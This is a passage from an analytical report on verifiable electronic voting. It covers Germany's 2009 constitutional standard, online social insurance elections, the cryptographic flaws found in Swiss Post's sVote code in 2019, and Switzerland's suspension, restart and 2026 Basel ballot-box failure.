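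Cryptographic verification is the hardest case, because it can provide very strong evidence that few people understand. Langer and her colleagues describe a scheme that Andrew Neff proposed in 2004. The voting machine creates an encrypted ballot with a row of several bit pairs for each candidate. The two bits in each pair are equal in the chosen candidate's row, (0,0) or (1,1), and different in all other rows, (0,1) or (1,0). The machine first commits to a bit for each pair in the chosen row. The voter then picks the left or right side of each pair, and the machine must reveal the bit on that side.

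An honest machine always reveals the bit it announced. A machine that has secretly given the vote to another candidate has unequal pairs in this row, so the bit it announces for each pair matches only one side. If the voter picks sides at random, the machine has a 1/2 chance of passing the check on one pair and a (1/2)^n chance of passing it on n pairs. With 20 pairs, that chance is less than one in a million. But a voter who does not follow this reasoning has to take an expert's word that the procedure proves anything.

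The same article describes a simpler paper scheme, Ronald Rivest's ThreeBallot. Each candidate has three boxes, one in each column. Voters mark two boxes for the candidate they want and one for each of the others, then keep a copy of one column as a receipt. They can later look up its number to check that the column was included in the count. To find a candidate's votes, officials subtract the number of voters from the candidate's marks, so 1,400 marks from 1,000 voters mean 400 votes. The scheme needs no cryptography, but voters have to mark candidates they oppose, which is confusing. Langer and her colleagues conclude that verification that requires nothing of voters seems hardly achievable.

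In *Verifizierbarkeit und Öffentlichkeitsgrundsatz bei elektronischen Wahlen*, Richter, Langer and colleagues argue that cryptographic verification could check an election far more thoroughly than the present paper system, even if every citizen used every opportunity to observe the paper vote. But only experts could carry out this verification, and the court requires a check that laypeople can perform. They therefore doubt that it would be lawful in federal elections unless the proofs can be made understandable to everyone.

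The German standard may therefore exclude the more powerful check in favour of one that more people understand. The best defence is that an election must also convince the people who lost it. If only cryptographers can follow the proof, citizens who dispute the result have to decide which cryptographer to believe, and most citizens cannot judge that either.

Supporters of cryptography can reply that a party could hire its own cryptographer instead of relying on a government institute. Their method also avoids the court's objection about timing, because the proofs concern the votes actually cast, not a sample machine examined months earlier. Both are advantages over certification, but neither meets the requirement that citizens can do the checking themselves. Germany can insist on this requirement with little difficulty because its paper elections work well. The requirement would be harder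 to justify for many AI systems, which have no version that a layperson could check.

Scholars have also criticised the judgment for leaving too much undefined. Langer and her colleagues note that it does not settle how strong verification must be, such as whether a voter should learn only that a vote was included or also that it was counted as intended. Opitz-Talidou (2009), in *Unconstitutional use of electronic voting machines*, reads the requirement as covering every electronic voting system, with or without a voting machine, but observes that the court did not address how people could come to trust complex computer procedures. The court would answer that parliament has wide discretion over how to run elections and that judges only set its limits. This is a fair division of work, but it left anyone hoping to introduce a paperless system unsure what would be lawful.

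### How a conditional ruling became a lasting stop

The judgment did not ban voting machines or set a deadline for new rules, yet the machines never returned, and nobody moved to adopt ones that would meet the court's conditions. Public dislike does not explain this, since NDI's *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany* reports that voters had found the machines easy to use and that officials had liked being able to run fewer polling stations with fewer staff.

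Cost is a better explanation. Seedorf says that machines had always been too expensive to buy, store, transport and maintain, and that they coped badly with different ballot papers. A printed record would add to the expense. The Chaos Computer Club welcomed the ruling in a March 2009 statement (CCC (2009)) and regarded the conditions as a de facto ban. In a passage reproduced by the dictionary site PONS, the club argues that the economic case for the machines fails as soon as one voter asks for a recount of paper ballots. This is too sweeping, since a recount in one polling station would not cancel the savings elsewhere, but a town council would still have to pay for the machine and keep the paper as well.

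It also mattered that Germany needed new action to bring voting machines back, whereas under the French freeze existing machines stay in service if nobody acts. The German court had removed the basis for using the machines, so the interior ministry would have had to write a new ordinance and a supplier would have had to build a machine to match. With so few towns using the machines, neither was under much pressure to do so. As late as January 2022, thirteen years after the court had found the 1975 ordinance unconstitutional, the Bundeswahlleiterin still listed it among the legal bases for voting machines.

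*The High Mass of democracy* (Fitzpatrick and Jöst, 2022) found no push by politicians for electronic voting in the debate on electoral reform, except for elections within parties. The Christian Democrats and the Left chose their leaders online during the pandemic, but they had to confirm the results by post.

### Online social insurance elections

Germany has gone further in elections that do not choose a parliament. Every six years, people with social insurance elect representatives to the bodies that run their pension and health insurers. Bagnato and Mueller-Toeroek call this the country's third-largest election, with about 52 million people entitled to vote, including foreigners who work in Germany. Most voters vote by post.

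Richter and his colleagues had argued that a weaker standard applies here, because these elections do not transfer the people's original authority to a parliament. Parliament creates the insurers' powers and may decide how members vote. They still proposed that, at a minimum, an electronic system should not take away laypeople's ability to follow the count, which they have with postal votes. The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2019) advised that the 2009 judgment had not ruled out voting over a network in principle.

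In September 2019, the association of substitute health funds called for an online option in the 2023 social insurance elections in vdek's *Politik muss jetzt die Stellschrauben für die Online-Sozialwahl stellen!* (2019). The labour ministry hesitated at first. According to Handelsblatt, its parliamentary state secretary spoke of many unresolved constitutional questions shortly before the cabinet approved a pilot. Five health insurers offered online voting alongside postal voting in 2023. The government judged the pilot a technical success, and a law in force since 22 January 2026 lets all branches of social insurance offer online voting permanently from the 2029 elections.

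The labour ministry issued the detailed rules on 12 June 2026. Under the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Dritte Verordnung zur Änderung der Wahlordnung für die Sozialversicherung* (2026), insurers may use only products certified to a Federal Office for Information Security standard. The product must generate cryptographic records of the election, and the system must keep a protected log that shows attempted attacks. If a fault occurs and the election committee cannot rule out manipulation, it must stop the affected online vote without counting it. Election commissioners then examine the process, with independent experts if they wish, and publish their findings.

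The government addressed the 2009 standard in its reasons for the draft, which appear in the Bundesrat's document of the same title (2026). It acknowledged that online voting does not let laypeople check an election without restriction. Members of the public cannot watch the count directly and need software tools or experts to verify it from the cryptographic records. The company that runs the election may supply a tool, provided that others can examine it independently, for example by reading its source code.

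Online voting in these elections therefore relies on certification, open code and expert verification. The court did not accept any of these as a substitute for the citizen's own check in federal elections. Online voting also falls short of the minimum that Richter and his colleagues proposed, since laypeople can no longer see the count itself. The lower stakes and the option to vote by post make this easier to defend than the timetable. Voters have one month after the final result is announced to verify the count, which is also the deadline for challenging it in court. The commissioners have six months from the end of voting to publish their report, so a voter who needs the report to understand the evidence may get it too late to sue.

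## What security audits can show: the Swiss source code review of 2019

Germany's online social insurance elections rely on certification and on experts who examine the evidence. Events in Switzerland in 2019 showed how much such checks can miss. Examiners had certified an earlier version of an internet voting system, and the authorities invited the public to attack its successor. The attackers did not change any votes, but cryptographers who read the successor's source code showed that an insider could change votes and still produce a mathematical proof that the count was correct.

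Scytl, a company in Barcelona, developed the sVote software for Swiss Post, the national postal service. Haines, Lewis and colleagues report in *How not to prove your election outcome* that four cantons had used version 1.0 since 2016 and that it was certified for use by up to 50 per cent of voters. Version 1.0 offered only individual verifiability. In 2018 Swiss Post proposed version 2.1 for up to 100 per cent of voters, for which Swiss law required complete verifiability.

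### How sVote handled a vote

Version 2.1 worked in five steps:

1. Before the election, a printing office posted each voter a sheet with a different secret code for every possible answer on the ballot.
2. The voter chose answers on a web page. The voter's device represented each answer by a small prime number, multiplied the primes together and encrypted the product. If 3 stood for "yes" to one question and 13 for "no" to another, the vote would be 39, which officials could later split back into 3 and 13.
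3. The device also sent encrypted data from which the servers worked out the codes for the chosen answers, with proofs that these data matched the vote. The servers returned the codes, and the voter compared them with the paper sheet before confirming the vote. If a corrupted device had changed "yes" to "no", the voter should have seen the wrong code.
4. After voting, four servers acted as a mix-net, shuffling the encrypted votes in turn and changing their encryption. Each server also removed part of the encryption.
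5. Each server produced one proof that it had shuffled the votes without altering them and another that it had decrypted them correctly. Auditors checked these proofs with software.

The proofs were zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing secret information, such as the order in which a server shuffled the votes.

The voter had to trust the printing office, which saw all the codes. The design otherwise assumed that attackers might control the voter's device and most of the servers. The result was supposed to be verifiable as long as at least one server component in each group and at least one auditor were honest. The proofs were therefore meant to catch dishonest insiders as well as outside hackers.

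### What the certificate and the intrusion test covered

Each canton had to have an independent body check that its system met the federal requirements. The Federal Chancellery's *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020) explains that the national accreditation service normally accredited these bodies, and that the checks were stricter if a canton wanted to offer online voting to more than 30 or 50 per cent of its voters. Certification also included an intrusion test by an accredited body, according to the Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*.

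The certification status of version 2.1 is less clear. Swiss Post called the source code it released on 7 February 2019 "certified", but Haines and colleagues say the application for certification was still pending when they began their work. On 22 February Scytl (2019), which made the system, declared that outside experts had already examined the cryptographic protocols, that nobody had found a vulnerability in them, and that the critics had mostly misunderstood them.

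The public intrusion test ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019. The official final report, *Vote électronique* (2019) by the Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzlei), says the test system had the same structure as the planned real one. Swiss Post switched off a tool that blocks suspicious internet addresses to avoid hindering participants. Rewards ranged from 100 Swiss francs for a minor improvement to 50,000 for a way to manipulate votes undetected, according to PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*.

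By the end of the test, 3,186 people had registered, but only 1,090 people or teams had logged in and 822 people had obtained voting cards. Eighty people submitted 173 reports. SCRT, the security company that ran the test for the authorities, accepted 16 as breaches of best practice, and the participants received 2,000 francs in total. Nobody broke into the system, manipulated a vote or found out how anyone had voted.

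The rules barred participants from attacking voters' devices, the cantons' systems or the printers, from overloading the servers, and from tricking staff with forged messages. Some of these limits were sensible, since a canton can hardly let strangers attack its working network. But complete verifiability is supposed to hold even when devices are corrupted and insiders are dishonest. The test excluded voters' devices and gave nobody an insider's position, so it could reveal little about whether Swiss Post's system met that standard.

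### A hidden relation between public numbers

On 12 March, while the test was still running, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) published *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, which described a flaw in the proof of honest shuffling. The flaw concerned the proof's commitments. A commitment is like a sealed envelope. A server fixes a number without revealing it, and can reveal it later. The proof works only if the server cannot change the number in between.

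A small example shows how this can go wrong. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The public numbers are g = 2 and h = 8. To commit to a number m, the server picks a random number r and publishes g^m × h^r.

- With m = 4 and r = 5, the result is 2^4 × 8^5 = 524,288, which leaves a remainder of 3.
- With m = 1 and r = 6, the result is 2^1 × 8^6, which is also 524,288 and also leaves 3.

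The server can therefore publish 3 as a commitment to 4 and later open it as a commitment to 1. Since 8 is 2^3, g^m × h^r = 2^(m + 3r), so lowering m by 3 and raising r by 1 leaves the result unchanged. Anyone who knows that h = g^3 can find such pairs, and the person checking the commitment sees nothing wrong.

Lewis and her colleagues give the general rule for commitments to many numbers at once. If each public number G_i equals H^(e_i) for a known exponent e_i, a commitment to the numbers a_i with randomness r also opens as the numbers b_i, with the new randomness

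r′ = r + Σ e_i(a_i − b_i).

In the example, H is 8 and G is 2. The exponent e is 4 because 8^4 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. The rule gives r′ = 5 + 4 × (4 − 1) = 17. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so 17 has the same effect as 6, the value used above.

With numbers this small, anyone could find the relation by trial and error. sVote used a prime about 2,048 binary digits long, and cryptographers assume that the search is infeasible at that size. But a server did not have to search. Its program created the public numbers by raising a base number to a random exponent, so the server knew the secret relation when it made them. Security then depended on the program deleting the exponent, and no auditor could confirm afterwards that it had.

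The proof of shuffling checks that the committed numbers describe a genuine reordering of the votes, and that applying this reordering to the incoming votes gives the outgoing ones. A server that knew the relation could open the same commitments in two ways, showing a genuine reordering for the first check and a false one for the second.

The researchers' example has four votes: two for one candidate, one for a second, and one that the first server cannot read. The server replaces one of the first candidate's votes with another for the second candidate, who now wins, and the proof still passes. To do this, the server needs the random numbers that voters' devices used to encrypt the votes it wants to change, which it could get from corrupted devices. The researchers also described an attack by the last server that doesn't require leaked random numbers, but works only if someone chose the election's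 other parameters in a particular way.

Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* accepted that the flaw could hide manipulation, but stressed that an attacker would have needed control of the company's secured infrastructure and help from several insiders. Those requirements made an attack less likely, but they are a poor defence of the proof, which was meant to catch insiders so that voters would not have to rely on Swiss Post's staff and buildings.

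### False decryption and misleading return codes

*How not to prove your election outcome* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) described a second flaw, in the proof that a server had decrypted the votes correctly. It was published on 25 March, the day after the intrusion test ended. In such a proof, the server must answer a challenge it could not choose. sVote computed the challenge from a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, but left part of the encrypted vote out of the hash. A cheating server could therefore compute the challenge first and then choose an encrypted vote to fit.

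This attack was cruder than the first. The server could cancel votes for a chosen party if it again had the random numbers from the voters' devices, but it could not turn them into votes for another party, because almost every false decryption would be a meaningless number. Anyone who investigated the cancelled votes would have found them odd, since the system should never have accepted them. But the audit procedure only put such votes in a file and confirmed that they were invalid, so the election would have passed the audit.

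The same mistake affected the proofs sent by the voter's device. A corrupted device could submit a meaningless vote and still obtain the codes the voter expected to see. Version 1.0, which had been used in real votes, had this flaw too. Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) argued that nobody could have manipulated earlier votes this way, because the invalid votes would have appeared at decryption. The Federal Chancellery (2019) said only that it had no indication of manipulation.

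Swiss Post's argument is better than the appeals to a clean record in France and the Netherlands, because this attack would have left a visible trace, while the voting machines in those countries left no trace of an altered vote. But the argument covers only the attack that Lewis and her colleagues described, and they did not rule out more dangerous uses of the same weakness.

Haines and colleagues later described an attack on version 2.1 that would have left nothing unusual to notice. A corrupted device and one dishonest server could change a "yes" to a "no" and still show the voter the code for "yes", even if all the servers meant to guard the return codes were honest. The attack required someone to choose the numbers representing the answers so that they had a hidden relation. The researchers generated suitable numbers in a few hours on an ordinary laptop.

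Another weakness is more debatable. The proofs showed that the return-code data for a voter's answers multiplied to the right product, but not that the data for each answer were right. A corrupted device could therefore change the vote on an important question, send the data for the voter's real choice on it, and put the compensating error in the data for a minor question, and every proof would still hold. The voter might see the right code for the important question and overlook the missing code for the minor one. Version 1.0 returned no codes in this situation, and the researchers were unsure whether the attack would work in practice. The weakness still shows that a proof can be correct without establishing what voters need to know.

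### Why the certifiers missed the flaws

In the Chancellery's 2020 report, the federal and cantonal steering committee for electronic voting concluded that the existing control and certification processes had missed the flaws and were not effective enough. The published evidence suggests several reasons for this failure.

First, the specification described the insecure way of generating the public numbers, so an examiner who compared the code with it would have found that they agreed. The instructions for auditors did not mention checking how the numbers were generated. Scytl later said that the program already contained code for generating them properly. But the program did not use that code, and as far as Haines and colleagues know, none of the official audits noticed.

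Scytl also had a formal proof of security, and the researchers saw no reason to think it contained an error. But the proof assumed that the shuffling was sound. For decryption, the document containing the proof described a method that appeared to be correct, while the specification and the program used a different one, so the proof did not cover the system Swiss Post was running.

Swiss Post said that the shuffling flaw had been known since 2017 and that Scytl had failed to correct it fully. Scytl (2019) rejected this two days later as a misinterpretation. If Swiss Post was right, the certification failure was worse than an oversight, because nobody had made sure that the repair of a known flaw worked.

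Commissioned reviews can also find such flaws. After March 2019 the Federal Chancellery commissioned a review of version 1.0. Its *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019* lists the reviewers, who included Pereira, Teague and a group from the Bern University of Applied Sciences. They found further vulnerabilities. Some of them had already found flaws in version 2.1 as volunteers, so the choice of examiner seems to matter at least as much as who pays. The experts whom the Chancellery consulted in 2020 similarly recommended independent examinations by people with the necessary expertise, including cryptographers, and did not consider certification crucial.

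### Finding no flaw and showing that there is none

A failed attack is some evidence that a system is secure, and it is stronger evidence if the attack would probably have succeeded against a flawed system. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has a serious flaw, and that a test would expose such a flaw one time in ten. If the system passes, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 47 per cent. If the test would expose a flaw nine times in ten, a pass lowers the chance to about 9 per cent.

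These figures are invented, but the Swiss intrusion test was surely closer to the weak test. The system passed despite having three critical flaws. More participants would not have helped much, because outsiders attacking the servers over the internet were poorly placed to find those flaws. Likewise, an AI developer who reports that testers failed to make a model misbehave has to explain what those testers could have found.

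Refuting a security claim is much easier than confirming one. Scytl and Swiss Post claimed, in effect, that nobody could produce a passing proof for altered votes, so one such proof is enough to show that the claim is false. The researchers published examples, and anyone with the code could run the checking software and see that it accepted them. The refutation did not depend on the researchers' reputation or on finding a real election in which someone had cheated. The Dutch campaigners had refuted the claims made for the Nedap machine in a similar way when they replaced its program.

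In response to the counterexample, the Federal Chancellery announced on 12 March that version 2.1 did not meet the legal requirements, because its proofs could not conclusively show whether anyone had manipulated the votes. It did not wait for evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The operator had the burden of proof from the start, whereas in the Netherlands the burden shifted to the operator only after a long dispute.

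Fixing the known flaws in a system does not prove that it is secure. Haines and colleagues had read only a small part of the code, and they saw no reason to believe that it would be free of flaws once the known ones were fixed. Later reviews confirmed their doubts. Haines, Pereira and Teague (2022), in *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System*, found that clearer documentation had exposed many existing problems that had been hard to see. Haines (2024), in *Final Report on Releases 1.4.0 to 1.4.3*, wrote that most of the earlier significant issues had been addressed, but that others kept emerging, including one that had been in the system for several years.

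A formal proof comes closest to showing that such a system has no flaw, because it covers every possible attack within its assumptions, which no amount of testing can do. But somebody then has to check that the assumptions hold in the running program. Scytl's proof failed because they did not, and the people who noticed had no part in writing the proof.

### The right to inspect and publish

The cryptographers could do this work because of an unusual rule in the Swiss Federal Chancellery's ordinance on electronic voting, which required operators of completely verifiable systems to publish their source code online free of charge. The ordinance also gave everyone the right to examine, change and run the code for "ideational" (non-commercial) purposes, and to write and publish studies about it.

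Swiss Post required people who wanted official access to the code to agree not to publish a vulnerability until 45 days after their last exchange with the owners about it. On a literal reading, each new message could have restarted the 45-day period. Critics argued that the terms restricted a right the ordinance granted, and that the code was too hard to read and too poorly documented to satisfy the law. The Chancellery told Swiss Post to review its terms.

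Lewis, Pereira and Teague never accepted the operator's conditions for access to the code. They downloaded an unofficial copy and asked researchers with official access to confirm that it was genuine. Scytl had warned that such copies could not be trusted and said it would answer only comments made through the official channel. The law had put the code into circulation, but if everyone had followed the official procedure, the public might not have learned of the most important finding, the shuffling flaw, until after the intrusion test had ended with a reassuring result.

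The ordinance of the Federal Chancellery (2022) has since tightened the rule. Operators must publish the documents in good time before using the system, in a form that is easy to read and analyse, and without requiring registration. Anyone may publish the flaws they find.

New South Wales, in Australia, had no such rule. Its iVote system also used Scytl software, but the public could not inspect the code before the state election of March 2019. Haines and colleagues report that iVote shared one of the flaws found in Switzerland. According to Scytl's *Source code for 2019 NSW state election online voting released*, the company supplied a patch before the election, in which more than 230,000 people voted through iVote, and the other Swiss findings were not relevant to iVote. Haines and colleagues believe the flaw would probably have gone unnoticed throughout the election without the Swiss disclosure.

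Publishing the code let specialists whom neither the operator nor the state had chosen contradict both. Ordinary voters still could not check anything for themselves. The German constitutional court had predicted this in 2009, and the Swiss review is consistent with that prediction, since everyone who found the critical flaws was a specialist.

### Did the system work as designed?

Swiss Post and the Chancellery could reasonably see the episode as a success. The law required disclosure so that outsiders would find flaws, and they found them before anyone had used version 2.1 in a real vote. Swiss Post said that this was the point of the exercise, and the Chancellery was satisfied that its measures had exposed the weaknesses. Swiss Post then withdrew the system from the vote of 19 May. Critics of the system partly agreed. Haines and colleagues thought it unfortunate to publish a system and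 then have to withdraw it, but much worse to learn of its flaws after an election.

The discovery was probably not luck, even though it depended on volunteers working in their spare time. Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni each found the shuffling flaw independently of Lewis, Pereira and Teague, all within about five weeks of the code's publication. By 29 March, reviewers of the code had submitted 84 findings, of which Swiss Post accepted 28 and classed three as critical. Participants in the intrusion test had submitted twice as many reports, none of them critical.

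The success was due to the disclosure rule, though, and is little evidence that the software was good. Scytl and Swiss Post had presented version 2.1 as ready for every voter in a canton, and without the rule it might well have gone into use with its flaws. The rule also did not protect people who had already voted with version 1.0. Because that version was not completely verifiable, the law did not require its code to be public. Voters in four cantons had used the certified system for up to three years before the release of version 2.1's code revealed that the return codes could mislead them.

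## Suspension and limited resumption in Switzerland

Switzerland held an online vote on 19 May 2019 and then none until 18 June 2023, partly because of the flaws in Swiss Post's code. In the meantime, the authorities drew up a list of tasks and made some of them conditions for resuming online voting.

### Who stopped internet voting in 2019

In December 2018 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, proposed to end the trial phase that had begun in 2004 and make internet voting a regular option alongside voting at polling stations and by post. The Federal Chancellery later reported that 19 cantons supported this in the consultation. Most political parties favoured internet voting in principle but thought it was too early for this step. On 26 June 2019, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Media releases*, the Federal Council shelved the proposal for the time being and told the Chancellery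 to redesign the trials.

That decision stopped an expansion, but the two systems the cantons were already using were shut down by their owners. Geneva had announced in November 2018, before anyone found the flaws in Swiss Post's code, that it would stop developing its own system, CHVote. It argued that a single canton should not have to build, run and pay for software of that size. It shut CHVote down in June 2019 because the Federal Council was going to decide too late whether cantons could use internet voting in that year's parliamentary election. Swiss Post gave up version 1.0 in July to concentrate on its completely verifiable successor.

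Some politicians wanted an explicit moratorium. A member of the federal parliament called for a halt, and the parliaments of Lucerne and St Gallen voted down motions to stop the trials in their cantons. The Federal Council never declared a moratorium, but when new rules came into force in 2022, the Chancellery announced that cantons could "once again apply" to offer internet voting, which implies that for some time they could not. The suppliers started the interruption, and the federal government continued it until the redesign was ready.

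The Swiss pause was less deliberate than it now looks. If Geneva had kept its system running, several cantons might have continued online voting during the review.

### Conditions for starting again

The Federal Council set four objectives for the redesign: better systems, effective oversight, more transparency and trust, and closer ties with researchers. These were too general to show when the pause should end. In November 2019 a steering committee of federal and cantonal officials set up a task force to turn them into specific measures. Eight cantons sent members. Swiss Post, the only remaining supplier, attended the meetings but had no say in the decisions.

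The task force first consulted 23 experts in computer science, cryptography and political science, who answered about 60 questions in early 2020. The pandemic prevented the planned workshops, so from May to July the experts argued in writing on an online platform, where they could answer one another. The platform recorded more than 700 responses.

Beyond repairs to the known flaws, the experts recommended that the servers and the checking software come from different makers, so that a mistake in one program would not disable every check. They proposed replacing the single intrusion test with a permanent programme that pays people for reporting errors, including those in the code and the documents. They thought authorities could accept minor defects, perhaps by comparing them with risks people already tolerate in postal voting, but should never accept an error in the cryptographic protocol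 or the code that implements it. With such a rule, officials know before a vote which findings should stop it.

The steering committee approved a catalogue of measures on 30 November 2020. Each measure had a responsible body and a deadline, and many were due before trials resumed. Before the first new trial, for example, Swiss Post had to be able to trace the software running in an election back to the version it had published and the examiners had approved.

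The authorities restarted the trials without software from different makers, although their expert advisers had called such diversity a basic condition for a trustworthy system. The committee postponed the measure, asking for a study within two years of the relaunch and allowing about five years for implementation, if the measure went ahead at all. The experts had acknowledged that it would be expensive and complicated to run.

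The task force's instructions help explain this. It was supposed to propose how to resume internet voting in stages, with Swiss Post's system back in use after the first. Its mandate named no finding that would have led Switzerland to give up internet voting instead. One defense is that most cantons and parties wanted internet voting and that giving it up was a political decision. But limiting the mandate in this way makes the review weaker evidence that the system deserved to return.

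The conditions did delay the restart. In July 2021 the Chancellery commissioned independent experts to examine the new system. They reported in April 2022 that it was much better but needed more work, some of it substantial. The revised rules took effect on 1 July 2022, but the Federal Council waited until 3 March 2023, when the examination was largely complete, to allow three cantons to resume.

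Under these rules, the federal government commissions the examinations, which had been the cantons' responsibility. The experts must repeat the full examination every two to three years. Swiss Post must also run a permanent error-reporting programme. By the end of March 2026, the programme had received 1,108 reports, six of them of high severity, and had paid out 244,900 euros, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's current risk assessment, *Risikobeurteilung Vote électronique der Bundeskanzlei 2026-2* (2026).

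### Licences, authorisations and caps

A canton needs two permissions to hold a federal vote online. The Federal Council grants a basic licence, which in practice has lasted about two years. The Chancellery then authorises each ballot after checking that the system complies with federal law. Elections to the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, need a special licence.

Unlike the French permissions for voting machines, both lapse unless renewed. Officials therefore have to review the system at regular intervals, though this doesn't guarantee that they review it thoroughly.

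Federal law also caps the share of voters who may vote electronically. Before 2019 the cap had three levels, set at 30, 50 or 100 per cent of a canton's voters and 10, 30 or 100 per cent of the national electorate. Swiss citizens living abroad did not count towards these limits. Since 2022 only the lowest level has remained, which limits electronic voting to 30 per cent of a canton's voters and 10 per cent of the national electorate.

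In 2018 complete verifiability was supposed to open internet voting to everyone, but it is now the minimum requirement for offering internet voting to fewer than a third of a canton's voters.

The trials have stayed far below the national cap. The Chancellery's figures show how many people received the material they needed to vote online:

| Ballot | Voters in Switzerland | Voters abroad | Share of the Swiss electorate |
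|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1,248 | 25,494 | 0.48% |
| June 2024 | 6,223 | 26,367 | 0.58% |
| November 2025 | 27,790 | 27,338 | 0.98% |
| March 2026, without Basel-Stadt | 32,158 | 17,264 | 0.87% |

The figures for the last two ballots are provisional. Nearly all the growth has been among residents, who outnumbered voters abroad for the first time in November 2025.

### The Basel ballot box

The most serious failure since the restart occurred in March 2026, when the canton of Basel-Stadt lost a password and could not open its electronic ballot box. It was unrelated to cryptographic proofs.

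The Canton of Neuchâtel's *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026), a joint review by five other cantons, explains how such a box works. Before each vote, officials generate two random passwords on a computer with no internet connection. The cantonal administrators keep one, and the electoral commission, which supervises the vote, keeps the other. Once the servers have shuffled and partly decrypted the votes, the two groups enter their passwords to remove the rest of the encryption, so neither group can read the votes alone.

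Each password has 50 characters, although at 7 bits per character 19 would provide the 128 bits of security the system needs. The cantons chose 50 so that nobody could memorise both passwords. Each password therefore existed only on three PIN-protected USB sticks, and ten wrong PIN entries permanently destroy the data on a stick. These measures protect the secrecy of the vote very well, but if officials lose either password, they can no longer count any of the votes in the box.

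On 5 March, three days before a federal vote, Basel-Stadt warned the other authorities that it might no longer have access to the administrators' password. It told the public the next day. According to Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt*, the electronic ballot box then held about 1,800 votes, about 3.4 per cent of all votes received by then. Every attempt to recover the password failed, and on 7 March the canton announced that it could not decrypt or count 2,048 votes. If both figures are right, about 250 of these votes arrived after the public warning.

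Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reports that about 10,300 Basel citizens living abroad and 30 voters with disabilities could vote online. The uncounted votes did not change any result, because the federal outcomes were clear and Basel had no cantonal proposals on the ballot. The trial's small size made a changed result less likely, but 2,000 votes can still decide a close referendum.

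Paper ballots did not help most of the affected voters, because by the Friday before the vote a ballot posted from abroad had little chance of arriving. Christine D'Souza, a former member of Basel's parliament who lives in Alsace, complained that the canton had told voters too late for them to vote again. A fallback such as postal voting works well if officials discover a fault before voting starts.

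One voter in Alsace filed a formal complaint, and on 17 March the cantonal government accepted that it had violated her political rights. She wanted it to address whether the State Chancellery, which runs Basel's elections, had also breached its duty of care, so she appealed to Switzerland's highest court. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reports that in November the court declared the appeal inadmissible because the government had already granted what she asked for. This left open whether the Chancellery had been careless.

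### Accident or sabotage

At first the canton said there was no sign of manipulation by outsiders. Basel's prosecutors then opened criminal proceedings. According to Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* (2026), the prosecutors' digital crime unit had found indications that justified an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. An initial suspicion is a low threshold that allows an investigation but falls far short of what is needed to accuse anyone.

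Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), a post on a security blog, examines whether three USB sticks could all fail by chance. If each stick had a 1 per cent chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The 1 per cent is invented, but any plausible figure makes three unrelated failures very unlikely, so the sticks probably failed for a common reason. That reason could be innocent, such as a mistake in preparing all three or a PIN that someone wrote down wrongly, so the calculation does little to distinguish an accident from sabotage.

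The canton blamed an external component, the USB stick, and stressed that Swiss Post's system had worked. Michael Hermann, a political scientist, objected that human error is part of the system too and that a secure system should rule it out. Ruling out all human error is too much to ask, but he is right to define the system more broadly than the canton did. The votes cannot be counted without the passwords stored on the USB sticks, so the sticks are as much a part of internet voting as the servers are.

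Basel commissioned an external investigation in March and suspended its trial until 31 December 2026. Inside IT reported on 30 November that the suspension was still in force, but did not report any findings from the investigation or any decision about 2027. The canton's federal licence runs until 6 June 2027, so it could still ask to rejoin before then.

Basel had been about to expand e-voting. The Regierungsrat Basel-Stadt's *Ratschlag betreffend die Finanzierung des E-Voting-Testbetriebs in den Jahren 2027-2036* (2025) records that the cantonal government decided in August 2025 to admit up to 30 per cent of resident voters, probably from the second half of 2026. The government also sought funding for another ten years. The same fault a year later could have deprived far more people of their vote, which is a good argument for expanding slowly.

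### Why the other cantons continued

Graubünden, St Gallen and Thurgau announced on 11 March, three days after the vote, that they would continue their trials. They pointed out that a trial phase is meant to provide practical experience and improve procedures. The Federal Chancellery told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the incident showed why trials are needed.

This argument has some merit, since the trial exposed a weakness while few people depended on the system. But the same argument would justify continuing after any failure. Limited trials and staged releases of AI systems both need an outcome, stated beforehand, that would end them.

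The cantons' practical changes are a better reason. They replaced the USB sticks and improved the instructions for creating and testing the copies. They checked who could open the safes, including with emergency keys and master passwords. They also stored an extra copy of the administrators' password on the encrypted disk of an offline computer. This copy would save the votes if all three sticks failed again, whatever the cause. It gives less protection against a dishonest insider, because the computer is also kept in a safe that the administrators are responsible for, though nobody is supposed to be able to open it alone.

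The joint review concluded that the procedures work if people follow them, and found no new threat. On 17 April the Federal Chancellery authorised the three cantons to offer online voting in June, judging a repeat of the Basel failure very unlikely. The investigations into the cause were still under way at the time.

In 2019 the Chancellery rejected version 2.1 without waiting for evidence of abuse. In 2026 it let the trials continue because there were no concrete indications against them, which put more of the burden of proof on the doubters. Part of this difference is reasonable, because officials notice at once when they cannot open a ballot box, whereas the flaws of 2019 could have hidden altered votes indefinitely. But the unresolved suspicion of fraud makes the 2026 decision harder to defend.

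The Chancellery's risk assessment is harder to defend. It lists the loss of votes already cast as a risk, and even mentions the deliberate destruction of whatever officials need to decrypt them. But this is not among the risks the Chancellery singles out. The Chancellery describes the Basel failure and still concludes that the situation has not changed significantly since January 2026.

### The trials in late 2026

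The failure did not stop new cantons from joining. Lucerne resumed online voting in September 2026 for about 7,000 voters living abroad and plans to include residents of six municipalities from 2028. Neuchâtel followed on 29 November with its first online vote since 2019. Geneva, which gave up its own system in 2019, wants to resume online voting from June 2027 using Swiss Post's system, according to Netzwoche's *Genf steht vor E-Voting-Comeback* (2026).

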